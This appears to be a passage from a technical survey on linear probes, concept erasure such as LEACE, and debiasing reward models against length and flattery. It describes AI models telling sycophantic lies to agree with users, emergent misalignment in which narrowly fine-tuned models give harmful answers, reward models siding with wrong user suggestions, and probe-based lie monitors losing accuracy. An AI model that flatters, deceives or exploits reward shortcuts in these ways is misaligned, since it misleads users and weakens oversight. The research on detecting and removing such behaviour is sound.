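How well a probe transfers also depends on the kind of falsehood. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and found that each transferred well to the others in Llama-3.3-70B. They then collected sycophantic lies by asking the model science and mathematics questions, asking again after a user with a stated expertise had suggested a different answer, and keeping the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. The probes scored about 0.55 on these. The probe trained on all the domains together, described earlier,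 did detect them, so a suitable direction exists, but training on the narrower data did not find it.

Further training can move the directions apart. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before instruction training and 0.62 in the finished chat model. In a smaller model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. A monitor built on an early version of a model could therefore become less accurate even if the questions people ask don't change.

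Ying and colleagues found that the geometry of two probes almost completely accounts for transfer between them. For probe weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, they compute

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the representations in the test domain. This explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine gives equal weight to thousands of directions along which the representations barely vary.

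The 98% is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B works in its own domain and probe A gives nearly the same scores there, A must work there too. Computing the formula requires $w_B$, which comes from labelled examples in the new domain. Researchers can therefore use it to explain a failure of transfer afterwards, but not to predict one in a domain without labels.

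### New combinations of familiar features

A linear probe can fail on new data even when the network represents every relevant feature and the probe made no mistakes in training. This can happen in *superposition*, when the network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then share directions and can be told apart only if few are active at once.

A small example shows how. Three features $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, each between 0 and 1, share two dimensions:

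$$h = z_1(1, 0) + z_2(0, 1) + z_3(-1, -1).$$

At most two of the $z_i$ are active at a time. The probe has to detect whether $z_1$ is above 0.5, and its training data contain only the pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ and $(z_2, z_3)$. Reading the first coordinate works perfectly on these data because it equals $z_1$ for the first pair and $-z_3$, which is never above 0.5, for the second.

Now let $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.6$, a combination absent from training. The representation is $(0.3, -0.6)$, and the probe wrongly classifies $z_1$ as low. If both features are uniformly distributed, its accuracy on inputs that combine them is 62.5%. The representation still determines $z_1$, because only one pair of non-negative features can produce $(0.3, -0.6)$. The second coordinate gives $z_3 = 0.6$, and the first then gives $z_1 = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$.

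*Sparse coding* automates this kind of reasoning. For each representation, it searches a *dictionary*, which lists each feature's direction, for the smallest set of active features that reproduces it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, of which 100 are active. Theory suggests that sparse coding then needs roughly 920 dimensions, while reading every feature linearly needs about 20,000. By these estimates, a typical layer of 4,096 dimensions is large enough for sparse coding but too small for reading every feature linearly.

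The simulations used some combinations of features for training and others for testing. Given the true dictionary, sparse coding reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. When it also had to learn the dictionary, with up to about 500 features, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With many more features, the learned directions were badly wrong and the linear probe did better.

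Sparse autoencoders, which replace the search with a fixed network, never consistently outperformed a probe on the raw representation. The reason is uncertain because the paper's two versions disagree. The abstract of the conference version attributes the result to the fixed network and states that running the search with the autoencoder's own dictionary substantially improves results on new combinations. The updated version concludes that this substitution doesn't help much and that the learned dictionary is the bottleneck.

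Sparse coding's advantage nearly disappears on real text. On eight classification datasets, using representations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These tests used familiar combinations of features, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations. It is therefore still unknown whether superposition explains any of the probe failures on language models described above.

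## Removing a shortcut from the representation

If researchers know the shortcut in advance, such as a digit's colour, they can find the directions that carry it, delete them, and rely on what remains. This requires labels for the shortcut but not several environments. It is hard to delete all of the shortcut without also deleting part of the target.

### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

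Training a probe for the unwanted concept and projecting out its direction is the obvious method, but it usually removes too little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that removing a probe's direction hurt a model's accuracy more than removing any of 200 control directions, but that the representation still contained the property afterwards.

The two-feature example shows why. Suppose someone wants to erase $Y$ itself during training, when $h_1 = Y + n_1$ and $h_2 = Y + n_2$. As before, the best probe weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the ratio 1 to 4. Projecting out the direction $(1, 4)$ leaves $4h_1 - h_2$, which equals $3Y$ plus noise and still has a correlation of 0.60 with $Y$. The direction to remove is instead $(1, 1)$, because $Y$ shifts $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. Removing it leaves $h_1 - h_2$, which is pure noise.

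*Least-squares concept erasure*, or LEACE, makes this correction in general. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive it in closed form, so it needs no gradient descent. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the representation $h$, and let $c$ list the covariance of each number in $h$ with the concept $Z$. For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

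$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot c}\; c, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} c.$$

The best least-squares probe has weights $w$, so the method reads the concept along $w$ but subtracts it along $c$, the direction in which the concept shifts the representation. In the example, $w$ is proportional to $(1, 4)$ and $c$ to $(1, 1)$.

LEACE edits the representation so that every class of the concept has the same average. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, for any convex loss. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average point. If all the classes share that point, always guessing the classifier's output there does at least as well as using the input. Among all linear edits that make the class averages equal, LEACE changes the representation least.

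The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If one class is split evenly between $-1$ and $1$ and the other is at 0, their averages match, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. The guarantee also holds exactly only on the data used to compute $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $c$. Finally, it concerns class averages over the whole population, which can match even when the class averages within a subgroup differ.

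The last limit probably explains a result on gender bias. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies and predicted each person's profession from them. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. The gap compares women and men *within* a profession, where their average representations can still differ.

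Later layers of a deep network could recompute the concept from any non-linear traces that remain. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase it at every layer in turn, fitting each edit on the output of the layers already edited. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses the information, though some of the increase could come from damage to related features.

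### When the target goes too

That damage is hard to avoid when the concept is a shortcut, because a shortcut is by definition correlated with the target. Let the target $Y$ and the shortcut $Z$ each be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let them agree in 90% of the training data. The representation keeps them on separate, perpendicular axes:

$$h_1 = Y + n_1, \qquad h_2 = Z + n_2,$$

where the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.5. Reading the sign of $h_1$ gives the target with 98% accuracy, and deleting $h_2$ would remove the shortcut at no cost.

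LEACE doesn't delete $h_2$. When $Z = 1$, the average of $h_1$ is 0.8, because $Y$ is usually 1 too. The direction separating the two shortcut groups is therefore $(0.8, 1)$, and removing it leaves only the reading

$$h_1 - 0.8h_2 = Y - 0.8Z + \text{noise}.$$

Erasure damages the signal most when the target and shortcut agree, which is the most common case. The signal in this reading then shrinks to $0.2Y$ and has the right sign only 62% of the time, compared with $1.8Y$ and 99.8% when they disagree.

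The same pattern appears in real networks. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, trained an image network on pictures of birds in which the background matched the bird's type 90% of the time. For one type of bird, the ordinary classifier scored 98% on the usual background and 77% on the unusual one. After LEACE, those scores were 61% and 91%.

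Removing a shortcut also weakens the target's signal when their directions overlap. Suppose the target moves the representation along $(1, 0)$ and the shortcut moves it along $(0.8, 0.6)$. Removing the shortcut's direction leaves only the perpendicular direction, $(0.6, -0.8)$, along which the target's signal has 60% of its original length. Unlike the loss in the previous example, which came from the correlation in the data, this loss is unavoidable because any linear reading that ignores the shortcut has to be perpendicular to the shortcut's direction.

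He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the correlation forces a choice. Take a linear reading of an edited representation, and suppose the edit hides the shortcut within each class of the target. The reading's average then depends only on the class: call it $m_1$ for one class and $m_0$ for the other. Its average among examples with a given shortcut value $z$ is

$$m_0 + P(\text{class } 1 \mid Z = z)\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

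Hiding the shortcut from linear classifiers in the whole population requires the average reading to be the same for both values of $z$. If target and shortcut are associated, this means $m_1 = m_0$, so the reading no longer separates the target's classes on average. In that case, an edit can keep a linear signal of the target while hiding the shortcut either within classes or in the whole population, but not both.

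Someone removing a shortcut usually wants the within-class version. He et al. modify LEACE to remove the difference between shortcut groups within each target class. In the example above, that difference is $(0, 1)$, so the edit deletes $h_2$ and keeps $h_1$. They tested the method on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the target and a chest tube as the unwanted concept. It recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, while leaving the tube about equally hard to detect within each diagnosis. Their aim was privacy rather than robustness, but the geometry is the same. The method needs examples labelled for both concepts, including enough of the rare combinations to estimate the averages.

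*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes another variant, which keeps LEACE's guarantee and also preserves the representation's covariance with the target. This could help a later layer that isn't retrained. In the two-dimensional example, however, a newly trained linear classifier would still receive only $h_1 - 0.8h_2$.

### Estimating both subspaces together

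Holstege and colleagues avoid the tilted direction by looking for the target and the shortcut at the same time. Their method assumes that the two subspaces are perpendicular, and works as follows:

1. Train one linear classifier for the shortcut and one for the target together, with the constraint that their weights be perpendicular.
2. Project out the target's direction and repeat, until no direction remains that predicts the target better than it predicts the shortcut.
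3. Accept the shortcut direction found in what is left if it beats guessing and predicts the shortcut better than the target. Project it out of the original representation.
4. Repeat the whole procedure until no further shortcut direction passes.

In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the constraint selects the two axes, because tilting either classifier towards the other's axis loses more than it gains.

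The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of target and shortcut when the two agreed in 90% of the training data. The first two tasks, on birds and blond hair, use the Waterbirds and CelebA photographs described earlier. The third is to detect contradictions between sentences, with a planted "!!" as the shortcut. Iterative projection is an older method that repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction.

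| Method | Birds (%) | Hair (%) | Contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| Iterative projection | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Joint estimation | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |

Joint estimation was clearly best on the images, where the older methods helped little or did harm. On text, LEACE was better. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT made the two concepts overlap, which would violate the assumption that their subspaces are perpendicular.

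They also fine-tuned BERT on data without any "!!", so it had no reason to use the punctuation. Removing the punctuation's subspace should then have left accuracy unchanged, but it did so only with joint estimation. With the other methods, accuracy fell more when the punctuation correlated more strongly with the target in the data used to fit them.

### Measuring the overlap in two small language models

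If overlap determines how much removing a shortcut harms the task, it would be useful to measure it beforehand. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains one probe for the task and one for the shortcut at every layer, and measures overlap as the absolute cosine of the angle between their weights. The study tested Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on three shortcuts. Two were planted in film reviews. In one, negative reviews appeared in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, each review began with "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" according to its sentiment. The third was a natural cue in pairs of sentences, where a large overlap in words suggests that the first sentence implies the second.

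When 99% of 2,000 training reviews had capitals, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. Singh then fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, with and without a penalty on the alignment between the task and shortcut directions.

| Shortcut | Model | Cosine without → with penalty | Accuracy without → with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 0.28 → 0.07 | 69.6 → 79.6 |
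| Capitals | Gemma | 0.23 → 0.05 | 61.2 → 71.2 |
| Word overlap | Llama | not reported here | 80.2 → 90.2 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | not reported here | 81.3 → 91.3 |

For the speaker labels, the cosine was already below 0.01, and the penalty made no meaningful difference. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task direction, not merely when a probe can decode it.

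These results need replication. All four gains across two models and two tasks are exactly 10.0 points, a surprising coincidence, and every run used the same random seed. In the smaller training runs, the speaker labels also opened a gap of about 30 points for Llama between reviews with the label and reviews without it. A model can add up two perpendicular signals when it makes its decision, so a small cosine doesn't show that it ignores the shortcut.

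### Easy features take up more room

Keeping only the directions along which the representation varies most can also lose the target. Principal component analysis does this, and researchers often use it to make a large representation manageable. It preserves important features only if they vary a lot.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows that the top principal components of a network's representation may not reveal everything the network has learned. Small networks were trained to report two independent facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the top two principal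 components showed two clusters defined entirely by the easy fact, with no visible trace of the hard one.

This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The bias appeared in several architectures, though Lampinen and colleagues note that some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weaken or reverse it.

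Shortcuts are often easier to learn than the target, so the bias toward high-variance directions matters for any search that starts from variance. Suppose a shortcut takes the values $\pm 3$ on one axis and the target takes $\pm 1$ on another, with almost no noise. Both are perfectly readable, but the first principal component captures 90% of the variance and contains no information about the target. LEACE avoids this particular problem because $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for differences in variance.

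### Removing directions during fine-tuning

The methods so far edit a representation after training. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead projects directions for an unwanted concept out of the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can't learn to rely on them. The aim is to change how the model generalises without changing its training data.

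An important test of this approach is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data fit both a narrow lesson ("write insecure code") and a broad one ("be malicious"), much as the mazes with red doors fit two goals.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied such a projection to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the model on identical responses, with the speaker described as dangerously reckless in one case and careful in the other. Since the words were the same, the differences between the activations reflected the described speaker. The main directions of these differences formed a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics, and the four subspaces largely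 overlapped.

| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions (%) |
|---|---|
| No projection | 27.7 |
| Random subspace projected out | 27.5 |
| Persona subspace projected out | 0.0 |

The projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The same judge's alignment rating determines this score, so anything that improves the model's behaviour everywhere automatically lowers it. But the result also fits the geometry above, since reckless advice on one topic may depend on the same directions as general recklessness.

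The effect of the intervention depended on its timing and form. Projecting the subspace out only after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, removed 36% of the misalignment. Projecting it out of the weight gradients instead of the activations had no effect. Nadaf also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a smaller model, in which subtracting a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute this to constant subtraction pushing the representation below its normal value, which training then compensates for. A projection instead sets the component to zero whatever its size.

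Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept much more of the narrow behaviour by using a penalty instead of a projection. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after harmful fine-tuning and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the harmful one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra loss. For a feature that misalignment raises, the loss is

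$$\lambda \max\big(0,\ z - z_{\text{base}}\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation and $z_{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The feature can still be active, but training pays a price for strengthening it.

Penalising these features cut emergent misalignment by 93% and the narrow behaviour by only 4%, averaged over six kinds of harmful training data. Features found with financial advice also worked for the other domains. Penalising random features had little or no such effect.

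When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties and even when they froze all the layers after the penalised one. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could also produce misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. The most likely explanation is that the original 20 features covered only part of the relevant subspace, and training produced misalignment through other features in it.

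### Directions that detect but do not control

These training experiments used directions that had a measured effect on behaviour, or tested them for one. A probe direction may not have been tested this way, and removing it can have an unexpected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter model at a point in training when it chooses the wrong one of two answers more often than the right one. A linear direction separated prompts with a repeated word from those without, and seemed a plausible cause of the errors. Removing it lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230, so the direction was not the source of the errors.

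*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's representation of true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features. Some features aligned only with a truth probe, while others also affected the model's answers. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features, but removing the shared features affected behaviour more. Using the probe alone to compare the two interventions would therefore have ranked their effects on behaviour in the wrong order. Removing the shared features changed 8% of the answers on 840 statements, nearly all from "true" to "false", so it biased the model's answers without making them more accurate.

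An experimenter therefore needs to check both that an intervention changed the intended property and that it left others alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure these as *completeness* and *selectivity*, using separate probes that played no part in the intervention. For the removal of a two-valued property, the separate probe should end up at 50–50. If it gives probabilities $p$ and $1 - p$, completeness is

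$$C = 1 - 2\,\big|p - \tfrac12\big|.$$

Selectivity $S$ is 1 if the probe's probabilities for another property stay the same, and falls towards 0 as they change. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of $C$ and $S$, $2CS/(C + S)$. For example, if the probe still assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% after removal, $C = 0.6$, and with $S = 0.9$ the reliability is 0.72. An intervention that does nothing has $S = 1$, but its reliability is zero if the probe was certain beforehand.

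Canby and colleagues tested BERT on choosing a singular or plural verb. They tried to change the model's representation of the subject's number while preserving its representation of the number of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that removed the subject's number were far less reliable than those that changed it from singular to plural or back. The more reliable interventions had larger effects on the model's answers. The removal methods were iterative projection and another predecessor of LEACE, so the comparison doesn't show how well LEACE would work. The scores also depend on how accurately the probes used for checking detect each property.

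## Separating quality from length and flattery in reward models

Chatbot developers can delete a shortcut only if they know what it is, and they can't list every shortcut in advance. This matters most for a *reward model*, a network that scores responses and whose scores are used to train another model. This training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raises the score by any means that work, including ones unrelated to quality.

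### Learning a score from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers show annotators a prompt $x$ with two responses and ask which is better. The model gives each response a score $r(x, y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the scores of the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ into a probability:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

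If one response scores 1 point higher than another, its predicted chance of being preferred is 73%, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the preferred response, over all the pairs. The score is usually a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of a language model's last-layer representation $h$, so it depends on one direction in that representation, much as a linear probe's output does.

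Preference data record which response won but not why. If the better response is also the longer one in most pairs, length predicts the winner, and a network can measure length far more easily than accuracy. Annotators may also like longer answers, in which case length itself influences the labels. Agreement with the user can predict or influence the labels in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that can affect the score, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the question.

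Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured such effects in five reward models. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics questions with right ones. The right answers were either about 171 words long or padded to about 477. Padding doesn't affect whether an answer is right, so it shouldn't change how often the right answer outscores the wrong one. In an older model, the right answer scored higher about half the time without padding and much more often with it. In several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, the right answer outscored the wrong one less often when it was padded.

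They also took questions that each reward model got right and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

Projecting out a single direction, the difference between the average representations of padded and concise answers, largely corrected the length bias. On a separate benchmark, the older model's rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07, and the five models' average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar projection couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage, apparently because agreement shares directions with useful information.

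### Recovering hidden variables

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover the hidden, or *latent*, variables $z$ that generate the observed data $x$. It assumes that there are only a few of these variables, that they produce the data through an unknown mixing function, $x = g(z)$, and that they may influence one another. If we could recover them for text, we could train a reward model on only the variables for quality.

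Without further assumptions, this is generally impossible. Suppose quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe

$$x_1 = \frac{q + \ell}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{q - \ell}{\sqrt2}.$$

Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The data fit equally well if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the hidden variables, and collecting more data won't show which explanation is right, so $q$ and $\ell$ are not *identifiable*. Independent component analysis, a classical method, can separate the variables if they are not normally distributed and the mixing is linear. If the mixing can be non-linear, infinitely many solutions remain even for independent variables.

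Researchers have therefore proposed many sets of extra assumptions. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, show that 30 existing results are special cases of one theorem, in which the extra information is always something known to stay the same. For example:

- Two views of the same scene share the exact values of some variables.
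- Datasets collected under different interventions share the distribution of the variables that the interventions don't affect.
- In a time series, unaffected variables follow the same rule from one step to the next.
- In invariant risk minimisation, the right features have the same relation to the label in every environment.

The theorem requires that the learned representation keep all the information about the unchanging variables and preserve whatever is known to stay the same, and that mixing in any other variable would break that invariance. The data then determine the unchanging variables as a block, up to an invertible transformation within that block. The changing variables generally cannot be identified.

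The invariance need not come from a real causal intervention. Yao and colleagues simulated a chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$, then drew new values of $z_2$ without updating $z_3$. This makes no causal sense, since changing a cause should change its effects, but it keeps the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_3$ the same. A standard method still recovered 86% of the variance of $z_1$ and 87% of the variance of $z_3$, but only 7% of the variance of $z_2$.

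The practical application is in ecology. The ISTAnt dataset contains videos of ants in groups of three, from an experiment on whether a chemical changes how much they groom. Biologists label some frames and a classifier labels the rest. Suppose the classifier overestimates grooming by 5 percentage points in the treated videos but not in the others. A true effect of 10 points then looks like 15, a relative bias of 50%.

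Yao and colleagues trained the classifier with a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the variance of its loss across videos. With $\lambda = 100$, the average relative bias over 20 runs fell from 100%, an error as large as the effect itself, to 20%. Making $\lambda$ too large undid the benefit. The estimate can also be biased even when the losses are equal, because a classifier could overestimate grooming in treated videos and underestimate it in the others while having the same loss on both.

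Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *Causal Lifting of Neural Representations*, showing that ordinary training can lead to invalid conclusions about a treatment even in a randomised experiment with unlimited training data. Their method uses the recorded experimental settings during training. With it, they transferred a classifier from their variant of the experiment to ISTAnt without any ISTAnt labels.

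Yao and colleagues' theory doesn't cover discrete variables or finite datasets. Both gaps matter for reward models, because an answer's correctness is often binary.

### Keeping what is independent of a stand-in

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to reward models. The paper assumes that latent variables $Z$ generate the prompt and response through an invertible function. In its first setting, the researcher also observes a stand-in $S$ for the spurious attribute, such as the response's length or whether it contains a certain phrase. Let $Z_C$ be the largest set of latent variables that are statistically independent of $S$, and let $Z_S$ be the others. The reward model should use only $Z_C$.

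They call $Z_C$ *subspace identifiable* if the learned variables $\hat Z_C$ are an invertible transformation of it. If $Z_C$ consists of accuracy and clarity, the learned variables could be the sum and difference of the two, or any invertible non-linear function of them, but a variable that added length to accuracy would not qualify. This is a looser sense of "subspace" than a linear projection, because $\hat Z_C$ can be a non-linear function of the text.

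A reward model trained on such a $\hat Z_C$ would be *counterfactually invariant* to $S$, meaning that its score for a response would stay the same if someone changed $S$ and everything that follows from it.

Their first theorem assumes that $S$ has a rich enough influence on $Z_S$. Take any event whose occurrence depends on $Z_S$, such as "the response is long and clear". Its probability must differ between at least two values of $S$. The proof is by contradiction:

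1. Training makes $\hat Z_C$ independent of $S$, so any event defined by $\hat Z_C$ has the same probability for every value of $S$.
2. If $\hat Z_C$ depended on $Z_S$, some event defined by $\hat Z_C$ would depend on $Z_S$ too.
3. By assumption, the probability of that event would change with $S$, which contradicts step 1.

So $\hat Z_C$ depends only on $Z_C$, and because the whole learned representation is invertible, it loses nothing of $Z_C$.

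Ng and colleagues state that two values of $S$ are enough, but with continuous latent variables two values can never satisfy the assumption. Suppose $S$ is "long" or "short", and a latent length $\ell$ is normal with variance 1 and mean 1 for long responses and $-1$ for short ones. The event that $\ell$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ depends on length but is equally likely in both groups. Similarly, $q + \ell^2$ has the same distribution in both groups, so it passes the independence test even though it mixes length into quality. The same problem arises for any two continuous distributions, because one can slide an interval along the line until it contains half of each.

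A third group with mean 3 would expose $q + \ell^2$, but Lyapunov's theorem on the ranges of measures implies that some such event exists for any finite number of groups. The theorem doesn't apply to a stand-in with a few values. Ruling out solutions such as $q + \ell^2$ would require another assumption, for instance that the mixing function is simple.

### Quality that varies with length

The definition of $Z_C$ causes a more practical problem. If thorough answers are longer on average, thoroughness isn't independent of length, so it belongs to $Z_S$, which the reward model doesn't use.

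Counterfactual invariance alone doesn't require scores to be statistically independent of length. If length is the sum of thoroughness and padding, two independent quantities with the same variance, then a score equal to thoroughness ignores padding but still has a correlation of 0.71 with length. An ideal judge could give such scores, but requiring independence from length would rule this judge out, because the requirement applies to length from content as well as length from padding.

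The same difficulty affects one of the paper's own tests. Ng and colleagues used questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. In the training data, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses when the user was right, and to 20% of the rejected responses when the user was wrong. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 80% of the responses with the phrase are correct. Correctness therefore statistically depends on the stand-in, so the theorem's definition counts it as a variable to discard. The same conflict arose with LEACE, where hiding a shortcut in the whole population also removed the correlated target.

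In practice, the method only discourages dependence. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a few noisy variables and reconstructs it from them. Its loss is

$$\text{reconstruction loss} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat Z \mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z \mid S)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C, S).$$

The middle term keeps the variables inferred from a text $T$ close to a learned distribution that may depend on $S$. HSIC measures statistical dependence and can detect non-linear relations. A small network then learns a reward from $\hat Z_C$ using the Bradley–Terry loss.

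On synthetic data with a two-valued stand-in, the learned and true versions of $Z_C$ predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83. Recovery was good, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because a two-valued stand-in can't meet the theorem's assumption.

The other test uses shoe reviews. In training, positive reviews mention colour and negative ones mention size, and the reward model has to prefer the right label for each review. Every review appears once with the right label and once with the wrong one, so correctness is independent of the stand-in. The table gives the lowest accuracy across test sets in which the researchers varied the link between shortcut and label.

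| Reward model trained on | Planted agreement | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text embeddings | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| The same, with an earlier invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| $\hat Z_C$ | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| $\hat Z_C$ and $\hat Z_S$ together | not reported | 0.55 |
| $\hat Z_S$ only | not reported | 0.53 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On the shoe reviews, most of the gain came from the autoencoder. Using all its variables, including the spurious ones, raised the worst accuracy from 0.31 to 0.55, and restricting the reward to $\hat Z_C$ added only 0.05. The restriction had a clearer effect on reliance on the colour and size cues, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15 on a separate measure. Accuracies of 0.60 and 0.63 are still low for a choice between two options. For planted agreement, Ng and colleagues also compared each model with one trained on data without the phrase. Their method stayed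 within 0.05 of this reference at every setting, while the ordinary reward model was sometimes more than 0.15 away.

### Using disagreement among annotators

The second theorem of Ng and colleagues needs no stand-in. It uses the fact that annotators have different tastes. Annotator $k$ gives the reward

$$R_k = W_k \cdot Z_{A_k} + \text{noise},$$

where $Z_{A_k}$ contains the latent variables that this annotator cares about and $W_k$ their weights. If one annotator cares about variables 1 to 4 and another about 3 to 5, they share variables 3 and 4. The theorem states that the shared variables are subspace identifiable under these assumptions:

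- The distribution of an annotator's rewards determines their average.
- The latent variables vary in all $n$ dimensions.
- The annotators' weights also span all $n$ dimensions, which takes at least $n$ annotators.
- Annotators who care about the same variables weight them in varied enough ways that no combination of those variables cancels out.

The proof first shows that any representation that predicts every annotator's rewards perfectly must be an invertible linear mixture of the true variables. It then imposes sparsity, which means the learned representation can't need more variables per annotator than the true one. Suppose some annotators care only about quality $q$, and others about both $q$ and length $\ell$. A representation consisting of $q + \ell$ and $\ell$ contains the same information as $q$ and $\ell$, but sparsity excludes it because it needs two variables to express the taste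 of someone who cares only about quality, since $q = (q + \ell) - \ell$.

Two more conditions must hold for the shared variables to be the unbiased ones. Every annotator must care about every genuine aspect of quality, and no spurious feature may influence all annotators. If every annotator slightly prefers longer answers, length is in the shared set and the reward model will keep it. Ng and colleagues state this limit. It is serious because people who share a culture, a set of instructions or a tight schedule are likely to share some biases too.

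The shared set is also likely to leave out some aspects of quality. If even one annotator never checks whether code runs, working code isn't in the set. The theorem needs many annotators with different tastes, and each additional one can shrink the set. A practical version would probably have to keep what *most* annotators care about, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes numerical rewards, while preference data usually contain only choices between two responses. Ng and colleagues tested only the setting with a stand-in.

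### Two channels and an adversary

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose CausalRM in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. CausalRM converts the language model's representation $h$ into two sets of noisy variables. The first, $z_c$, has 128 numbers and is meant to hold what matters for the reward. The second, $z_n$, has 512 and is meant to hold everything else. The method needs neither a stand-in nor several annotators.

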